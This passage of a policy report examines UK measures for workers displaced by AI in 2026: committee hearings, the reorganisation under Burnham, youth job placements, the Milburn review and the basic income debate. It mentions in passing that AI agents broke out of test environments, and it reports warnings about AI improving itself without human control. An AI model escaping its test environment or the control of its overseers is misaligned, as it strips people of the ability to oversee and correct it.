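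The Labour MP Justin Madders said he had seen little about the AI and the Future of Work Unit since the January press release. He asked what it had been doing, how many people worked there, how often it met and when it would publish something. Narayan replied that the unit had become the AI Economics Institute after Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, broadened its role in a lecture. In June it had published its first major work, which used private companies' data to track AI's effect on jobs almost as it happened. Narayan didn't give a staff number, but said the institute was recruiting and offered to send Madders the figure later.

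Dearden told MPs that the evidence on whether AI was significantly reducing employment was "quite inconclusive". She had been slightly firmer a month earlier, when her written answer of 5 June referred to "limited conclusive evidence" that AI was reducing employment at all (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Automation*, 2026). Narayan went further at the hearing, saying that national data showed no net job loss in Britain and no consistent pattern by age, sex or region. The first claim fits the employment figures, but the claim about age is harder to accept, because Klein Teeselink had found that firms exposed to AI cut junior positions in particular, and young people accounted for most of the recent rise in unemployment.

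Narayan also told the committee that there were "good reasons for people to be worried". He said AI was spreading unusually fast and could do a growing share of the tasks in well-paid office jobs, many of them held by women. That sounds like an argument for preparing before the national figures change. When Chris Bloore, another Labour MP, asked Dearden what work her department had done on the jobs that people could lose if retraining failed, she talked about secure work, fairness and involving employees in decisions, but didn't describe a plan for large job losses.

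The ministers did report some practical measures. Dearden had that day opened a consultation on how employers use technology to monitor workers, with options ranging from guidance to new regulation. The resulting measures could protect workers from unfair treatment by software, but would not stop employers from replacing them. The Labour MP Allison Gardner had told Vickers that employers should have to justify redundancies caused by automation and help the affected workers learn new skills. McDougall mentioned forthcoming jobs plans for the industries the government wanted to grow. These would consider AI's effect on each industry's workforce and might provide some of the planning that Clancy had asked for. He was also working on a "tech town" experiment in Barnsley, South Yorkshire, to find out what happens when public and private support for AI is concentrated in one place.

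At the end, Byrne asked each minister to advise the next prime minister on using AI for good. McDougall recommended getting more businesses to adopt technology, Dearden wanted workers to have a say in how employers use it, and Narayan spoke about British chips, regional industries and national security. None of them mentioned supporting people who lost their jobs.

Earlier that afternoon the committee had heard from economists, Martha Lane-Fox and the TUC, in what Byrne described as the last stage of the inquiry. By early November the committee had listed no report from it, so the government had no report to respond to. By then the committee had been renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and had a new priority, a long-term inquiry into AI. It opened that inquiry on 14 October, the day after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told it about the safety concerns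 that had led them to leave, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report from the new inquiry, on 18 November. It uses some of the evidence from the workforce hearings, but all ten gaps it identifies in British policy concern the safety of AI systems. MPs had good reason to put safety first after a year in which AI agents broke out of test environments, but this left ministers with no recommendations on displaced workers to accept or reject. The committee plans more reports and could still return to jobs.

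### Burnham's reorganisation

Burnham abolished DSIT on taking office on 20 July. The business journalist Paul Jones (2026) reports in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* that most of its work went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds. Kendall and Reeves, the ministers who had launched the unit and broadened its role, both lost their posts within two months of the institute's launch. Matt Clifford, whose plan had shaped Starmer's AI policy, called the abolition "a big mistake" because it would tie up senior officials in a reorganisation at a critical time. Jones names no new investment minister, so it is not clear who took over Stockwood's job of attracting investment.

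Four days later Burnham set up an AI Taskforce to direct the government's strategy, chaired by Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. Narayan, who had defended Starmer's policy before the committee, became the taskforce's lead minister and gained the right to attend cabinet. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the taskforce was to transform public services and bring growth to the whole country, and Burnham wanted AI to produce "good growth in every postcode". The announcement does not mention displaced workers. It put the prime minister's office in charge of the AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems for dangers, but did not say where the AI Economics Institute would go now that one of its two parent departments had closed.

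Burnham's early decisions suggest more continuity with Starmer than people imply when they sometimes credit him with rejecting the "tech boosterism" of the Starmer years. He promoted Narayan and later refused to pause the building of data centres, though he may still differ from Starmer in where he wants the benefits to go. The phrase comes from the July hearing, where Byrne said the Financial Times had reported that Burnham's team was worried about an American-centred approach of that kind. The report described his advisers' views before he took office and was not a government statement.

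UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026) has the best summary of the help available. The Labour MP Afzal Khan had asked what the DWP was doing about the risk that AI would displace workers, and Andrew Western answered for the department on 8 September. He listed the AI Economics Institute, the AI Skills Boost, TechFirst (a technology training programme supporting more than 400,000 young people), apprenticeships, and AI placements under the Jobs Guarantee, which pays for temporary work for unemployed young people.

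Western did not mention universal credit or jobseeker's allowance, which his department pays, or the unemployment insurance due to replace jobseeker's allowance. His omission of the new insurance suggests that ministers did not see it as part of their preparation for AI. Western said the institute's research would allow the government to "respond to labour market shocks", but did not say how.

### Help for people under 25

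The Jobs Guarantee came closest to giving an income to people who could not find work. Reeves announced it in September 2025, promising paid work to young people who had been on universal credit for 18 months without earning or learning. The government says participants receive the minimum wage and additional support. Ministers later committed another £1bn to youth employment and opened the guarantee to everyone aged 18 to 24 on unemployment-related benefits.

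The Learning and Work Institute's *There's one million NEETs in the UK* estimates that £400m to £500m of this money could pay for 40,000 more placements. That works out at £10,000 to £12,500 for each six-month placement, compared with £7,330 for a full year of the planned unemployment insurance. The placement costs more but also provides experience, which graduates lack when employers stop recruiting juniors. But about three-quarters of NEETs (people not in employment, education or training) don't claim unemployment-related benefits, so they don't qualify. And if the 18-month wait still applies, a graduate who finished university in the summer of 2026 would become eligible for the guarantee in 2028.

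The government also asked Alan Milburn, a former Labour health secretary, to investigate why so many young people were out of work. In June, a minister told the Commons that Milburn's interim report was "a call to action" and promised to go further after the final one, according to Westminster Brief's *Milburn Review*. The government has backed the 278-page final report, *From a Welfare State to a Working State*, according to *A Working State Needs a Basic Income* (Lee, 2026).

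Milburn proposed a means-tested Youth Allowance for young people who accept certain obligations. It would include a minimum income and let them do some part-time work before their payments fell. Lee also describes guarantees of opportunity and support, an AI Youth Observatory to track entry-level jobs, and an ambition to cut the share of young people not in education, employment or training (NEET) to 5%. The rate was 12.7% in summer 2026, so reaching 5% would mean finding work or education for about 580,000 people.

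The proposed Youth Allowance would fill one of the largest gaps in Stockwood's "concessionary arrangement", which offered nothing to graduates who had never had a job. They might receive the allowance without having to show that AI was to blame, and the observatory might warn ministers early that firms were recruiting fewer of them. But in late November the allowance was still a proposal, and it would do nothing for older workers.

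### Burnham and a universal basic income

Burnham was more sympathetic to a UBI than Starmer had been. Two days after he became prime minister, the Big Issue's *Could Andy Burnham introduce a universal basic income?* (2026) reported that he had previously supported the idea and that Westminster had often dismissed it as too expensive. By early December, his government had not adopted a UBI or announced a trial of one, but it does not appear to have ruled one out.

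The Milburn review instead leaned towards payments with means tests and obligations. Lee sits on the executive committee of the Basic Income Earth Network, which promotes research and debate on basic income. He argued that means-tested payments discourage progress because they shrink as people earn more, and that administering Milburn's guarantees would absorb money that could go directly to young people. He suggested that a basic income could start with the young. The government was backing Milburn that same month, so Lee was proposing a change of course.

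In January Stockwood said that people were "definitely talking about" a UBI. Ten months later the government had not published a cost estimate or a consultation, or put a minister in charge of the idea.

### The AI cabinet committee

On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. His main concern was safety. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI systems came close to improving themselves without human control, and called for international agreement on transparency, independent checks and preventing misuse. The title of the Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), reflected the same theme.

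张 (2026) reports in *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the committee is meant to seize the opportunities of AI while managing its risks, and that Burnham told MPs the technology could create good jobs. The committee's purpose could cover job losses, but neither Self nor 张 mentions them among the risks. Burnham's decision to chair the committee himself could still help displaced workers, because the Treasury, the DWP and the business department would all have to agree on a new payment, and a prime minister can settle disputes between them.

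The DWP had a more urgent problem with AI that week. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham confirms that attackers had used AI tools against the department's computer systems three days earlier. Officials took some services offline as a precaution, though regular payments continued. If such an attack had come during a wave of redundancies, new claimants might have waited longer than the usual five weeks for their first payment.

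### The measures by kind

A displaced worker over 24 could take a free course and use an AI tool to look for work, but no measure introduced in 2026 would have replaced any of her lost wages.

| Kind | Measure | Who it was for | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | AI and the Future of Work Unit, absorbed by the AI Economics Institute in June | Ministers and officials | First findings published in June |
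| Training | AI Skills Boost | All adults | 1.7 million courses completed by June |
| Training | TechFirst, including TechLocal | Young people, new technology workers and employers | Over 400,000 young people receiving support |
| Job placement | Jobs Guarantee | People aged 18 to 24 on unemployment-related benefits | Expanded, with perhaps 40,000 extra placements |
| Job placement | AI jobs tool | People out of work | Announced in June |
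| Income support | Unemployment insurance, proposed in March 2025 | People with enough National Insurance contributions | Details undecided |
| Income support | Youth Allowance, from the Milburn review | Young people who accept obligations | Proposed |
| Income support | Payment for displaced workers | – | None announced |
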